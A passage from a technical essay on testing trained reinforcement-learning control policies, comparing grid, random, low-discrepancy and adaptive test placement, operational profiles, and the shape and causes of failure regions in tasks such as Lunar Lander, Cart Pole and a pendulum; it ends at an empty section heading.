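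The grid loses much of its advantage on smaller discs. It finds a disc covering 0.025 per cent of the square, with a radius of about 18, in 40 per cent of positions, compared with 33 per cent for 1,600 random tests. The grid's chance of finding the strip also depends on the strip's direction. If the strip is tilted by only three degrees, it crosses the rows at many different offsets, and the same grid finds it about 80 per cent of the time.

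If all the failures on the real map formed one solid disc, it would have a radius of 80, and an 18 by 18 grid of 324 tests would always find it. But this guarantee holds only for solid regions, and the corner of the map where failures are dense may not be solid.

A grid with no failures doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate either. The policy could fail on 98 per cent of the square, everywhere except within half a unit of each column, and still pass all 1,600 tests. No sensible policy would behave like this, but ruling it out takes a proof about the starts between the grid points. Researchers have attempted such proofs for aircraft collision avoidance.

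### Shifted grids and low-discrepancy sequences

One remedy is to shift the whole grid by a random amount, up to one spacing along each axis, and wrap any points that leave the square around to the opposite side. Every push is then equally likely to be tested, so the fraction of tests that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. The guarantee still holds for any disc that lies entirely inside the square. But a single shifted grid has points in the vertical strip only 4 per cent of the time.

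The tester can also split the 1,600 tests into 16 grids of 10 by 10 and shift each one independently. Each grid has a 1 per cent chance of finding the strip, and together they find it 15 per cent of the time. They find the disc 81 per cent of the time, so finding it is no longer certain. Splitting further brings the results closer to those of random testing, because 1,600 independently shifted grids of one point each are the same as random testing.

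Skewing the grid works much better on this example. Number the columns i and the rows j from 0 to 39, and place the tests at these distances from the lower left corner of the square:

$$x = 50i + 1.25j, \qquad y = 50j + 1.25i$$

The horizontal values of the 1,600 tests are now all different and spaced 1.25 units apart, and so are their vertical values. Any strip 2 units wide that crosses the whole square parallel to either axis therefore contains at least one test. The gaps inside the grid have also shrunk slightly, to a radius of 34.5, so every disc of radius 35.7 that lies wholly inside the square contains at least one test too.

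| 1,600 tests | Finds the disc | Finds the strip |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 100% | 4% |
| 16 shifted grids of 100 | 81% | 15% |
| Skewed grid | 100% | 100% |
| Random starts | 80% | 80% |

The rows of the skewed grid rise one unit for every 40, so the grid misses a strip 2 units wide with exactly that slope 96 per cent of the time. Every regular grid has directions in which it can miss a narrow strip, and skewing only moves those directions away from the axes. That is still useful because the axes represent physical quantities, and a policy may well react to each separately.

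Low-discrepancy sequences are a more general way of spreading tests. The discrepancy of N points is the largest difference, over all rectangles B with sides parallel to the axes, between the share of the points in B and B's share of the area:

$$D_N = \sup_B \left| \frac{\text{points in } B}{N} - \frac{\text{area of } B}{\text{area of the square}} \right|$$

A very thin rectangle around one column of the 40 by 40 grid has almost no area but contains 40 of the 1,600 points, so the grid's discrepancy is at least 2.5 per cent. With N points, this figure falls only as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a square grid, while the discrepancy of a good sequence falls almost as fast as 1/N.

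The Halton sequence is one of the easiest to construct. It places each test by writing the test's number in base 2 for the horizontal position and base 3 for the vertical, then reversing the digits and putting them after the point. Test number 6 is 110 in base 2, which becomes 0.011, or 0.375 in decimal. In base 3 it is 20, which becomes 0.02, or two ninths. The test therefore goes 37.5 per cent of the way across the square and 22.2 per cent of the way up, which is a push of about (−250, −556).

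Counting from test 0, the first 1,024 tests have horizontal values 1.95 units apart, so any full-length vertical strip 2 units wide must contain a test. After 1,458 tests, the vertical values are at most 1.83 units apart, so the same is true of horizontal strips. The guarantee for discs is weaker. If the square is divided into 32 columns and 27 rows, the first 864 tests put exactly one test in each cell. Each cell has a diagonal of 97 units, so any disc of radius 97 centred in the square contains a whole cell and therefore a test. This radius is much larger than the square grid's 35.4, although the sequence probably does better in practice than this rough argument shows. The tester can also stop the sequence early or extend it without starting again, whereas a half-finished grid leaves large areas empty.

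Of these arrangements, the Clopper-Pearson bound applies only to fully random testing, because the points in the others depend on each other. A tester with 1,600 runs could draw 600 starts at random to get a bound on the failure rate and spread the other 1,000 evenly to look for regions where the policy fails. If all 600 random starts pass, the bound is 0.5 per cent.

### What an average conceals

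Clustering also matters once a policy is in use, because operators may use some starts more than others. In the extreme case, all 20,000 failing square units lie in one of the 100 cells of 200 by 200 units, so half of the starts in that cell fail and no starts elsewhere do. The overall failure rate is still 0.5 per cent, but an operator who often starts from that cell loses about half of the craft launched there. A hundred random tests would include one start from the cell on average, and would miss it entirely 37 per cent of the time.

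Failures are even harder to see in the mean reward. GS and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that people still evaluate trained policies mainly by expected return, the average total reward of a run, under normal conditions. They were describing reinforcement learning in general, but the lander's manual also sets its standard in terms of reward. A crash lowers a run's total by about 200 points, so if one run in 200 crashes, the mean falls by about one point. If the totals of successful landings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a mean over 100 runs has a standard error of two points, so a one-point drop can't be distinguished from noise. Testers could report the number of failures beside the mean without doing any more runs.

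The failure count in turn depends on the test oracle, the rule that decides whether a run failed. One of the car policies that GS and colleagues tested had no task failures in 10,000 runs but exceeded its safety limit in almost 20 per cent of them. They therefore count a run as a failure if it fails either the task or the safety requirement.

### Starts in use and starts under test

The tester chose to draw pushes uniformly from the square, but the pushes the lander receives in use may be distributed differently. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's performance as a mean over a stated distribution of environments, so the result depends on that distribution. Software reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs a program will receive in use its operational profile, and the standard reference is a 1993 article by John Musa.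 A program that processes a thousand payments for every refund is reliable in practice if its payments work, even if a quarter of its code handles refunds badly. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) argues that anyone assessing a neural network's reliability should model the profile explicitly.

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, apply the idea to trained policies. Instead of the probability of failure per random demand, which engineers estimate for ordinary software, they estimate the probability of a crash per random initial state. They divide the possible starts into cells and weight each cell's failure rate by how often a run begins there, which turns the integral for the overall failure rate θ into a sum.

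Each quadrant of the lander's square contains a million of the four million grid points. If 80 per cent of the roughly 20,000 failures were in the lower right quadrant, that quadrant would have 16,000 failures in a million starts, a rate of 1.6 per cent. The other three would have 4,000 failures in three million, or 0.13 per cent. With the same policy, the failure rate would rise from 0.5 to 1.6 per cent if every landing in use started with a push down and to the right, and fall to 0.13 per cent if none did. If half did, the rate would be 0.87 per cent.

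The change further weakens the evidence from a small test set. Of 100 uniform starts, about 25 fall in the lower right quadrant. If all 100 pass, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 per cent overall but 11 per cent for that quadrant. A similar bound can be calculated without checking where each start fell. If no start is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in testing. Concentrating all starts in one quadrant makes each start there four times as likely, so the bound is four times 2.95 per cent, or about 12 per cent.

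When some tests have failed, the tester can correct for the change by weighting each failure by the probability density of its start in use divided by the density of that start in testing. In the example, a failure in the lower right quadrant counts four times and a failure anywhere else counts zero. Some testers deliberately choose dangerous starts and correct with the same weights, which becomes important on tasks too large for a grid. Weights can't help if no test failed, because the weighted count is still zero. They also can't help with starts outside the tested range, such as a push of 1,200 when the lander was tested only with pushes up to 1,000.

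Someone also has to find out what the profile is. Dong and colleagues started a small underwater vehicle, which docks in a cage, from random places in a water tank. They updated their estimate of the distribution after every 50 starts, and the difference between successive estimates approached zero. This is good evidence that they had enough starts to describe their own experiments. But a crew at sea might release the vehicle from quite different positions, and more starts in the tank wouldn't reveal this.

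Conditions other than the start can also change, sometimes with a much larger effect. GS and colleagues tested a policy that steers a simulated robot to a goal. It failed in 2.9 per cent of runs with clean observations, within their 5 per cent limit, but in 39 per cent when they added a small amount of random noise to the observations. No reweighting of the clean runs could have predicted that increase.

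## Eight training algorithms on three control tasks

The lander maps described so far belong to particular public policies. If failures depend mostly on the task, an old policy's map shows where to test a new one first. If each new policy fails in entirely different places, each needs its own map. To find out, Lin and colleagues trained policies with different algorithms on the same tasks and compared where they failed.

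### Nine policies

The three tasks were the lander, with pushes of up to 1,500 on each axis, and two others from Gymnasium, Cart Pole and Mountain Car. In Cart Pole, the policy pushes a cart left or right at every step to keep a pole balanced on it. A run fails if, within 500 steps, the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre. In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley and has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb the hill on the right. A run fails if the car takes more than 200 steps to reach the flag at the top.

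| Task | Training algorithms | What describes a start | Starts judged hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | A2C, QRDQN, PPO | Cart position and speed, pole angle and rate of turn | All four numbers at their limits |
| Lunar Lander | SAC, TD3, PPO | Horizontal and vertical push | The corners of the square |
| Mountain Car | DDPG, TRPO, TQC | Car position and speed | At rest near the bottom of the valley |

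PPO appears twice, so the nine policies come from eight algorithms. The algorithms differ a good deal. For example, PPO adjusts the policy directly in small steps, while QRDQN learns to predict the total reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest predicted total.

Lin and colleagues worked out the hardest starts from the task descriptions. A cart that starts far from the centre, already moving and with its pole tilted, has the least room for error. A lander that starts with a strong push has to shed the most speed, and a car at rest at the bottom of the valley has no momentum to use.

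They then ran up to 100,000 tests on each policy and plotted the results. The failures formed blocks in the regions they had judged hardest, and these blocks recurred across training algorithms on the same task. They also found point failures scattered elsewhere but reported no strips. They concluded that a tester's judgement about hard regions depends largely on the task and carries over from one policy to another.

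### Failure regions in ordinary software

People had found connected failures in ordinary software long before. In *Data diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1988) proposed rerunning a failed program on the same data expressed slightly differently. This helps only if the re-expressed data falls outside the failure region, so they examined the shape of such regions. According to *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009), the failing inputs in their small sample of numerical programs formed "locally continuous" regions. George Finelli of NASA reported similar groupings a few years after Ammann and Knight.

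Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, studied 30 known defects in two programs written to decide when a nuclear reactor should shut down. For each defect, he started from a failing input and plotted 15 two-dimensional slices of the input space around it. The failures from all 30 defects formed connected regions, though many of the regions were angular and elongated.

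He also explained the shapes. The programs combine several measurements into a figure for reactor power. If a defect affects only a narrow range of power values, the program fails on every combination of measurements that gives a power in that range. These combinations form a diagonal band in the input space. Later steps in the program can remove parts of the band. For example, if an alarm is already on for a correct reason, a second, faulty reason doesn't change the output.

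Under Bishop's explanation, one defect can also produce several separate regions if the calculations before it jump between values instead of changing smoothly. Trained policies have many such jumps. The Cart Pole policy switches abruptly from pushing left to pushing right, and a lander's leg either touches the ground or doesn't. A single weakness could therefore appear on the map as many small patches, which may explain some of the scattered failures, although Lin and colleagues didn't investigate their origin.

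Bishop cautioned that his reactor programs were fairly simple and that many of the defects were large and were caught during development. Still, several quite different studies agreed. Chan and others, who introduced the block, strip and point classes in 1996, argued that blocks and strips were much more common than points.

### Adaptive random testing and its cost

Adaptive random testing exploits connected failures by generating several random candidates for each test and running the one furthest from all earlier tests. Chen, Leung and Mak tried it in the original paper, *Adaptive Random Testing* (2004), on 12 small numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors and failure rates between 0.03 and 0.18 per cent. With ten candidates per test, it found the first failure in fewer tests than random testing did on all 12 programs. It needed 34 to 52 per cent fewer tests on nine programs,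 11 per cent fewer on one, and less than 2 per cent fewer on two.

Choosing tests this way is slow because each of the ten candidates needs a distance to every earlier test. Choosing n tests requires about 5n² distances, or 5 million for 1,000 tests and 50 billion for 100,000. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with inserted errors and concluded that the method is probably too slow in most situations. On a small program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. They also criticized earlier studies for using programs that failed unrealistically often. When failures are that common, the search stops before it has computed many distances, which hides how slow the method can be.

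Bertrand Meyer, whose group had extended the method to object-oriented programs, accepted part of this. In *Testing insights* (2011), he agreed that total time matters more than the number of tests. His group's version had needed fewer tests than random testing to find the first fault, but had taken 1.6 times as long. But he rejected conclusions drawn from inserted errors, because these tend to be slips such as a minus sign in place of a plus, while the interesting faults come from mistakes in a programmer's reasoning. The objection also applies to the 2004 experiment, which used the same kind of errors.

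In *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams*, Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2024) responded by reducing the computation required. Their method keeps a running count of the short sequences in earlier tests and chooses new tests that make this collection more varied, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of tests instead of its square. On six web applications, it covered on average four times as many distinct targets as random testing.

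The time needed to calculate distances is a much smaller problem for trained policies, because the tests themselves are slow. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a random lander test took about 24 milliseconds, so 1,000 of them take 24 seconds. An ordinary computer can calculate 5 million distances between pairs of pushes in well under a second. The criticism would matter again with millions of tests or a much faster simulator.

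### Placing a test in the widest gap

Lin and colleagues call their own method Prior Random Testing. It also spreads tests out, but it begins with the regions the tester expects to be difficult. The first starting condition is random, and the method builds each later one in four steps.

1. For each quantity that describes a start, sort the values tested so far and find the widest gap. A gap between two tested values counts at half its width, since a new value in the middle is only that far from its neighbours. A gap between a tested value and the limit of the range counts in full.
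2. Choose the quantity with the widest gap relative to its range. Place the new value in the middle of that gap, or at the limit if the gap is at the end of the range.
3. Keep only the earlier tests in which this quantity had a similar value.
4. Repeat the first three steps for the remaining quantities, using only the tests that are left.

Suppose the first random push on the lander is 300 to the right and 600 down. The widest horizontal gap is the 1,800 units to the left limit, and the widest vertical gap is the 2,100 units to the upper limit. The vertical gap is wider, so the new vertical value is 1,500. The horizontal value then becomes −1,500, which puts the second test in the upper left corner of the square.

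The new value isn't placed exactly. If m is the target from step 2 and w the size of the gap as counted in step 1, the method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and sets

$$v = m \pm |1-2u|^{\lambda}\,w$$

where the sign depends on u and keeps v inside the range. With λ = 1, the value could fall anywhere in the gap with equal probability. Lin and colleagues set λ to 20, which places it within 2 per cent of w from the target in 82 per cent of draws.

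Prior Random Testing tests the edges of the input space early because it counts gaps at the limits in full. Adaptive random testing also favors the edges, but Chen, Kuo and Liu treated this as a flaw and designed new versions to offset it. Prior Random Testing relies on it because the hardest starts in Cart Pole and the lander task should be at the edges. In Mountain Car, they should be in the middle, so the method flips each half of every range. Positions of −1 and 0, the left and right limits, both become −0.5.

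These steps don't depend on rewards or on whether earlier runs passed, so a tester could list every start before the first run and use the same list for every policy.

### Tests to first failure

In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues measured how quickly each search method finds its first failure. They used one policy for each of the three tasks and a fourth for Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot whose starting state takes 47 numbers to describe. For each task, they repeated the training until they had a policy that failed at least once but fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests. They ran every search method 20 times and averaged the number of tests it needed to find a failure.

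| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100,000 random tests | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
| Prior Random Testing | 62.65 | 70.15 | 444.3 | 524.9 |
| Random testing | 491.5 | 532.8 | 2,177.1 | 1,261.3 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341.4 | 616.1 | 96.0 | 1,268.0 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,616.5 | 566.9 | 656.1 | 1,789.3 |

Compared with random testing, the savings are 87 per cent on Cart Pole and the lander, 80 per cent on Mountain Car and 58 per cent on Humanoid. These averages are rough, because the number of random tests to first failure varies widely. Chen, Kuo and Merkel showed in *On the statistical properties of the F-measure* that it follows a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is nearly as large as its mean. An average over 20 campaigns therefore has a standard error of about 22 per cent. Merkel had already warned in his 2005 doctoral thesis,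 *Analysis and enhancements of adaptive random testing*, that accurate comparisons of this kind need very large samples.

A better estimate for random testing is one divided by the failure rate, which is the expected number of tests needed to find a failure. The 100,000 random tests give 442 for Cart Pole, 610 for the lander, 1,786 for Mountain Car and 893 for Humanoid. Against these figures, the savings are 86, 88, 75 and 41 per cent. The first three hardly change, but the Humanoid saving is noticeably smaller. Lin and colleagues give the minimum saving as 40 per cent in one place and 50 per cent in another. On Humanoid, their method also wasn't significantly better than MAP-Elites or CureFuzz, another fuzzer.

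MDPFuzz had the best result on Mountain Car, at 96 tests, but the table doesn't count the 2,000 random starts that both fuzzers received first. The policy had passed from all of these starts. At a failure rate of 0.056 per cent, 2,000 random starts have a 67 per cent chance of including at least one failure. A tester who had to collect the starts would therefore often have found a failure before MDPFuzz made its first guided choice.

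### How much a search can gain without knowing where to look

Chen and Merkel (2008), in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, concluded that a search that knows the size, shape and orientation of the failure region, but not its location, can reduce the expected number of tests to first failure by at most half compared with random testing.

A short argument shows why. If the tester has no idea where the region is, each single test has the same probability θ of hitting it, where θ is the failure rate. The probability that test number i is the first to fail therefore can't be more than θ. The best a search can do is to avoid overlap between tests, so that each of the first 1/θ tests has the full probability θ of being the first failure. The average is then

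$$F_{\min} = \theta\left(1 + 2 + \dots + \frac{1}{\theta}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\theta}+1\right)$$

or just over half of the 1/θ that random testing needs. A grid fitted to the shape of the region achieves this. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *A Revisit of Three Studies Related to Random Testing*, compare it to a fishing net made for fish of a known size and shape.

The limit is an average over all possible failure locations, so a search can beat it on a particular program by luck. Adaptive random testing saved 52 per cent on one of the 12 programs in the 2004 experiment, perhaps because the failures lay near an edge, where the method places tests early. The other large savings, between 34 and 48 per cent, were already close to the limit. The 2015 paper concluded that researchers should stop trying to spread tests more evenly and instead reduce the effort of spreading them,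 or use partial knowledge of where failures are likely.

Prior Random Testing uses partial knowledge of this kind, and its results can be compared with the limit.

| Expected or average tests to first failure | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing, from the failure rate | 442 | 610 | 1,786 | 893 |
| Lowest possible without location knowledge | 222 | 305 | 893 | 447 |
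| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

On the first three tasks it needed a quarter to half of the tests the limit allows. An even spread alone can't explain this, so the judgement about difficult regions must have contributed. On Humanoid the result stayed above the limit, so it is no evidence that the judgement helped. But a few hundred tests can hardly cover 47 quantities evenly, so the preference for extreme values may well have helped there too.

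Even rough knowledge of where the failures lie can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If all the lander's failures lay in the lower right quarter of the square, a tester who knew this could draw random pushes from that quarter alone and would need about 152 tests on average, half as many as the best search without location knowledge. The judgement about location doesn't have to be exact. In Mountain Car, the failures were concentrated around a position of −0.3, a fifth of the range away from the middle, and the method was still four times as fast as random testing. If the judgement is completely wrong, the early tests are wasted and the method's only remaining advantage is that it spreads tests evenly.

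### Where reward leads a search

Lin and colleagues plotted the total reward from 10,000 random starts on each of the three tasks to explain why the searches that use reward performed so differently across them.

In Cart Pole, the policy earns one point for every step it survives, so every passing run earns exactly 500, whether it starts right beside a failure region or far from one. That explains why MDPFuzz didn't beat random testing, but not why it needed about five times as many tests. The likely reason is that MDPFuzz makes small changes to starts from a pool of 2,000, all of which passed. If failures are connected, starts close to a passing one will usually pass too.

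In Mountain Car, each step subtracts one point from the total reward, and a run fails after 200 steps. A car that barely reaches the flag in time scores nearly −200, so the total reward indicates how close a run came to failing. In the plot, low rewards surrounded the failure region, so a search that follows low rewards reaches that region from any side.

On the lander, some pushes near the middle of the square led to safe landings with low rewards, while the failures lay in the lower right. MDPFuzz put many of its tests in the middle and needed 616 tests on average, about the same as the 610 expected for random testing. Mazouni and Gotlieb had also found that the two methods performed about equally on their lander, but didn't establish why. Low-reward landings far from the failures would explain their result, but they used a different policy and didn't publish a reward map.

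MAP-Elites did no better than random testing here either, although it found about three times as many failures as random testing in the diversity study. Its advantage there probably comes from keeping failing starts and changing them further, which it can do only after finding a first failure. A tester who wants to know whether a policy fails at all should therefore use a different method from one who wants many examples of failure. Building on known failures can also leave others undiscovered. On Cart Pole, MAP-Elites missed the failures near the left limit of the cart's position at low speed, and Lin and colleagues expected that more tests would hardly have helped.

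### Task, policy or test range

Lin and colleagues' lander policy failed mainly when pushed down and to the right. The four-million-point map and the random tests by Gross and colleagues showed the same pattern. Those two studies may have used the same public policy, but Lin and colleagues trained their own. At least two separately trained policies therefore share this weakness, which supports the idea that the task causes it.

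But task difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern. The testers had judged all four corners of the lander's square to be hardest, but the failures were concentrated near one. Apart from the terrain, the simulator treats left and right almost alike, so a push down and to the left should be about as difficult as one down and to the right.

Cart Pole shows this more clearly because the task is exactly symmetrical. If a sequence of pushes balances the pole from one start, the same sequence with left and right swapped balances it from the mirror-image start. Yet the Cart Pole policy in the cost experiment failed only on the left side. It passed from the mirror images of its failing starts, which were exactly as hard. The pushes from those passes, with left and right swapped, would have balanced the pole from the failing starts, so the failures were avoidable. It seems that the task causes failures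 to occur near the limits and the policy determines which limits those are.

The widened test ranges could also explain the failures. Five ninths of the lander's square, including all four corners, lie outside the simulator's default range of 1,000 units. In Cart Pole, Gymnasium normally starts the cart within 0.05 units of the centre, but the tests went out to 0.9. Lin and colleagues don't state whether they also widened the ranges during training. If they didn't, the policies may have failed at the edges because they had rarely trained on similar starting conditions, which would affect every training algorithm.

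Mountain Car is the best evidence against that explanation. By default, the car starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4, so the region judged hardest is also where training episodes start. The failures were just outside that range, not at the far edges, where starts are least like those in training. Testing the explanation on the other two tasks would require training policies on the full test range and mapping their failures again.

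The choice of policies also matters. In the cost experiment, retraining until a policy failed fewer than 500 of 100,000 tests excluded every policy with a large failure region, wherever it was. The remaining failures are more likely to come from the hardest starts. Lin and colleagues don't mention such a limit for all nine policies in the comparison of shapes, so the study doesn't rule out that a less successfully trained policy had a large failure region among the easy starts.

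They also judged the shapes by eye. They didn't measure how many failing starts have failing neighbours, or how far the failures of two policies overlap. The overlap would be easy to measure, because Prior Random Testing can use the same list of starts for every policy. If two policies each failed from 0.16 per cent of the square and their failures were unrelated, only about one in 600 of the first policy's failing starts would also fail under the second. Even a 10 per cent overlap would be strong evidence of a shared cause.

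Some of the point failures may be small regions. On the lander, 100,000 tests leave about 9.5 units between neighbours, compared with about one unit on the four-million-point grid, so an isolated failure could be a patch several units wide. The Cart Pole tests are much sparser, since 100,000 starts spread over four quantities amount to fewer than 18 values for each. A region covering a twentieth of the range in every quantity would contain less than one test on average. Flat plots also show only two of the four quantities at a time, so failures that look like one block of positions and speeds may have very different pole angles and not be connected.

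## A pendulum and the edges of its failure region

Lin and colleagues found failures that recurred across training algorithms, but couldn't tell how much of the pattern came from the task and how much from the policies. These are easier to separate with a pendulum, because its angle and speed completely describe a start, and a short calculation shows where failure becomes unavoidable.

The pendulum is a rigid rod with a motor at its pivot, and the policy has to keep it upright. If θ is the angle from upright and u is the push of the motor, the rod moves according to

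$$\ddot\theta = a\sin\theta - b\,\dot\theta + u, \qquad |u|\le \bar u$$

The first term is gravity, the second is friction, and ū is the strongest push the motor can give. Meskin (2026), in *Koopman Greedy Spiking Control for Nonlinear Systems under Firing-Rate Limits*, sets a = 9.81, b = 0.1 and ū = 6. With these values, the motor can hold the rod against gravity only up to the angle where 9.81 sin θ = 6, or 0.66 radians (about 38 degrees). A rod that leans further falls even under a full push, unless it is already swinging back towards upright fast enough.

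### One run from each side

Suppose a run fails if the rod passes the horizontal within five seconds. The controller pushes towards upright at full strength until the rod turns back, and friction is small enough to ignore. During the push, the quantity

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2 + a\cos\theta + \bar u\,\theta$$

stays constant, where ω is the speed away from upright. The last two terms act like a hill with its top at 38 degrees, where they add up to 11.71. The rod gets over the top only if E is larger than that.

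Two runs start at 17 degrees (0.3 radians). In one, the rod starts out moving away from upright at 1.0 radians per second, so E is 11.67. The rod slows, stops at about 32 degrees, and the motor pushes it back. In the other, it starts at 1.1 radians per second, so E is 11.78. This rod is still moving at 0.37 radians per second when it passes 38 degrees. By then gravity is stronger than the motor, and the rod drops past the horizontal roughly a second later. The boundary between the two outcomes is at a starting speed of 1.04 radians per second.

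The same calculation gives a limit of 1.95 radians per second for a rod that starts upright and zero for one that starts at 38 degrees. These limits, plotted against the angle, form a smooth curve that separates passes from failures. No controller with this motor can move the curve outwards, because a weaker push would leave the rod moving faster at every angle.

Runs that start close to the curve take longer to separate, because the rod nearly comes to rest around 38 degrees. Small differences between runs grow there by a factor of e about every 0.36 seconds, so halving a start's distance from the curve delays the outcome by about a quarter of a second but doesn't change it.

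### Why a failing start has failing neighbours

The pendulum's failures form a region for a reason that applies to many other tasks. One step of the run, including the policy's action, is $s_{t+1} = f_\pi(s_t)$. Let m(x) be the largest angle the rod reaches within T steps from start x. A run fails if m(x) exceeds a limit L.

If $f_\pi$ is continuous, a small change in the state before a step causes only a small change in the state after it. The same is true over T steps, and for the largest angle reached during them. If a start x fails by a margin μ, so that m(x) = L + μ, then there is a distance δ such that m differs from m(x) by less than μ at every start within δ of x. All of those starts fail too, so every failing start has a small disc of failing starts around it and none is isolated.

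If one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most K, with K no smaller than 1, then

$$\delta = \frac{\mu}{K^{T}}$$

is small enough. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, assume that such a K exists and call this a weak assumption, which even neural network policies satisfy. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) derives a related bound for a trained network on a simulated pendulum: how small a change to the start must be for the final states to stay within 0.05 of each other.

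The guaranteed disc can be too small to be useful to a tester. Near upright and without control, differences between runs of Meskin's pendulum grow by a factor of about 22 in one second and nearly 5 million in five. At that rate, δ would be about 0.005 radians for a run that crosses the limit by 0.1 radians after one second, and 0.00000002 radians for one that does so after five. Actual failure regions are usually much larger, because differences rarely grow at the highest rate throughout a run.

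The failure region also depends on the deadline. Suppose a controller can swing the rod up from every start except hanging perfectly still, where it does nothing. If failure means never reaching upright, that is the only start that fails. Starts very close to it also fail if failure means being far from upright after 20 seconds, because the controller needs longer than that to build up the swing.

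### Jumps, contacts and long runs

Many policies, including those for Cart Pole, choose from a short list of actions, so their choice can't change gradually. The argument still holds if the chosen action scores higher than the others by some margin at every step, because a small enough change to the start then leaves the whole sequence of actions the same. It fails only for runs in which the top actions tie exactly at some step. But in a run of 500 steps, a small change could flip the action at any step, so the discs may be tiny and a failure region may break up into many patches.

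Contacts cause the same problem. If a lander's leg just clears a bump in one run and clips it in the next, the lander's speed after the bump will be quite different in the two runs. Again, a small enough change in the starting conditions is harmless unless the leg only grazes the bump.

In long runs, small differences can grow steadily until they change the outcome, without any sudden jump. A small separation grows roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$, where the Lyapunov exponent λ is the average growth rate. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines the Lyapunov time as 1/λ and treats it as the horizon beyond which predictions become meaningless. When λ is positive, each additional Lyapunov time makes the guaranteed disc about 2.7 times smaller.

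### Mapping the basin of attraction

Control theorists have long drawn maps like these, though they usually mark the starting states from which the controller succeeds, called the basin of attraction. Richards and colleagues mapped this basin for a pendulum with a limited motor by simulating every state on a grid and counting those that returned to upright. Their controller was a standard linear formula with its output capped at the motor's limit. The neural network in their title was used to prove safety and did not control the pendulum.

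The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that falls at every step. If it falls everywhere below a certain level, every run that starts below that level stays below it. The usual choice is a quadratic function, which always gives an ellipse that fits the true basin poorly. Richards and colleagues trained a network to adjust the shape until it covered most of the basin. *Adaptive Data Harvesting for Efficient Neural Network Learning with Universal Constraints* (2026) repeats this approach and finds that the edge is the hardest part to learn, since states on either side of it can be arbitrarily close together.

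Meskin mapped a controller that was learned from data and acts in short kicks. A hundred times a second, it can change the rod's speed by 0.06 radians per second in either direction or do nothing. Kicking every time in the same direction gives the average limit of 6 used above. The controller picks the kick that most reduces a score based mainly on the rod's energy and a measure of how fast it is tipping away from upright. Meskin fitted both to 300 two-second runs of the uncontrolled pendulum, without reinforcement learning or a neural network.

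He ran each controller from 1,681 starts on a 41 by 41 grid of angles and speeds. A run passed if the rod was nearly upright and nearly still after 20 seconds. He also calculated the area in which a Lyapunov function proves that the rod stays close to upright, checking the condition on an 801 by 801 grid.

| Controller | Starts that pass | Area with a proof (radians × radians per second) |
|---|---|---|
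| Linear baseline | 73.9% | 8.45 |
| Learned, weights set by hand | 99.94% | 5.13 |
| Learned, weights chosen to enlarge the proof | 97.4% | 9.21 |
| The same, with a minimum weight on energy | 99.9% | 6.69 |
| Learned, energy left out | 42.5% | not given |

The controller that passes from the most starts has the smallest proven area. If the grid covers the range the training data came from (the full circle and speeds up to 8 radians per second), its total area is about 100, and the proof covers 5 per cent of it. The proofs apply only near upright, where energy hardly matters, so choosing the weights to enlarge the proven area reduces the weight on energy and weakens the swing-up from far away.

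The hand-weighted controller failed from a single start, near 143 degrees on one side. This is the second angle at which a full push exactly balances gravity, so the controller keeps pushing in the same direction and the rod hangs at a slant. If nudged slightly, the rod would swing back to this position, so nearby starts probably get stuck as well. The isolated point on the map is then probably part of a small region that fits between the grid's other points, which would be about 9 degrees and 0.4 radians per second apart on the range assumed above.

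Assuming the grid was symmetric, the mirror-image start on the other side passed, which is odd because gravity and the motor act the same way on both sides. The learned formula for energy is slightly asymmetric, though, because the fit left in a small term, −0.0037 sin θ, that changes sign between the two sides. That could be enough to make the rod get stuck on only one side, although Meskin didn't test this.

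### Three causes and what each predicts

A policy can fail from a group of starts because the machine is too weak to succeed from there, because training rarely covered the situations those runs lead to, or because this particular network happened to learn something wrong. Retraining the policy should help distinguish these causes.

| Cause | Retrained with a new random seed | Retrained from different starts |
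|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | The region stays | The region stays |
| Thin training coverage | The region mostly stays | The region follows the gaps in training |
| Errors peculiar to one network | The region moves | The region moves, with no clear link to the training starts |

The predictions for physical limits assume good policies, since a bad one also fails elsewhere.

#### Physical limits

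The curve calculated above is a purely physical limit only because its test oracle counts passing the horizontal as failure, so every controller fails from beyond it. Under Meskin's oracle, the rod can get upright by any path. From a lean of 1 radian, well beyond the holding limit, his learned controller swings the rod up and stabilises it, while the linear baseline fails.

On his grid, the baseline failed from 438 starts, and the learned controller passed from 437 of them with the same motor, so at most one of these failures can be due to the motor alone. The motor's limit still influences where the baseline fails, typically where gravity exceeds the available push, but the failures are due to the controller. The one-sided failures in Cart Pole fit the same pattern.

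#### Thin training coverage

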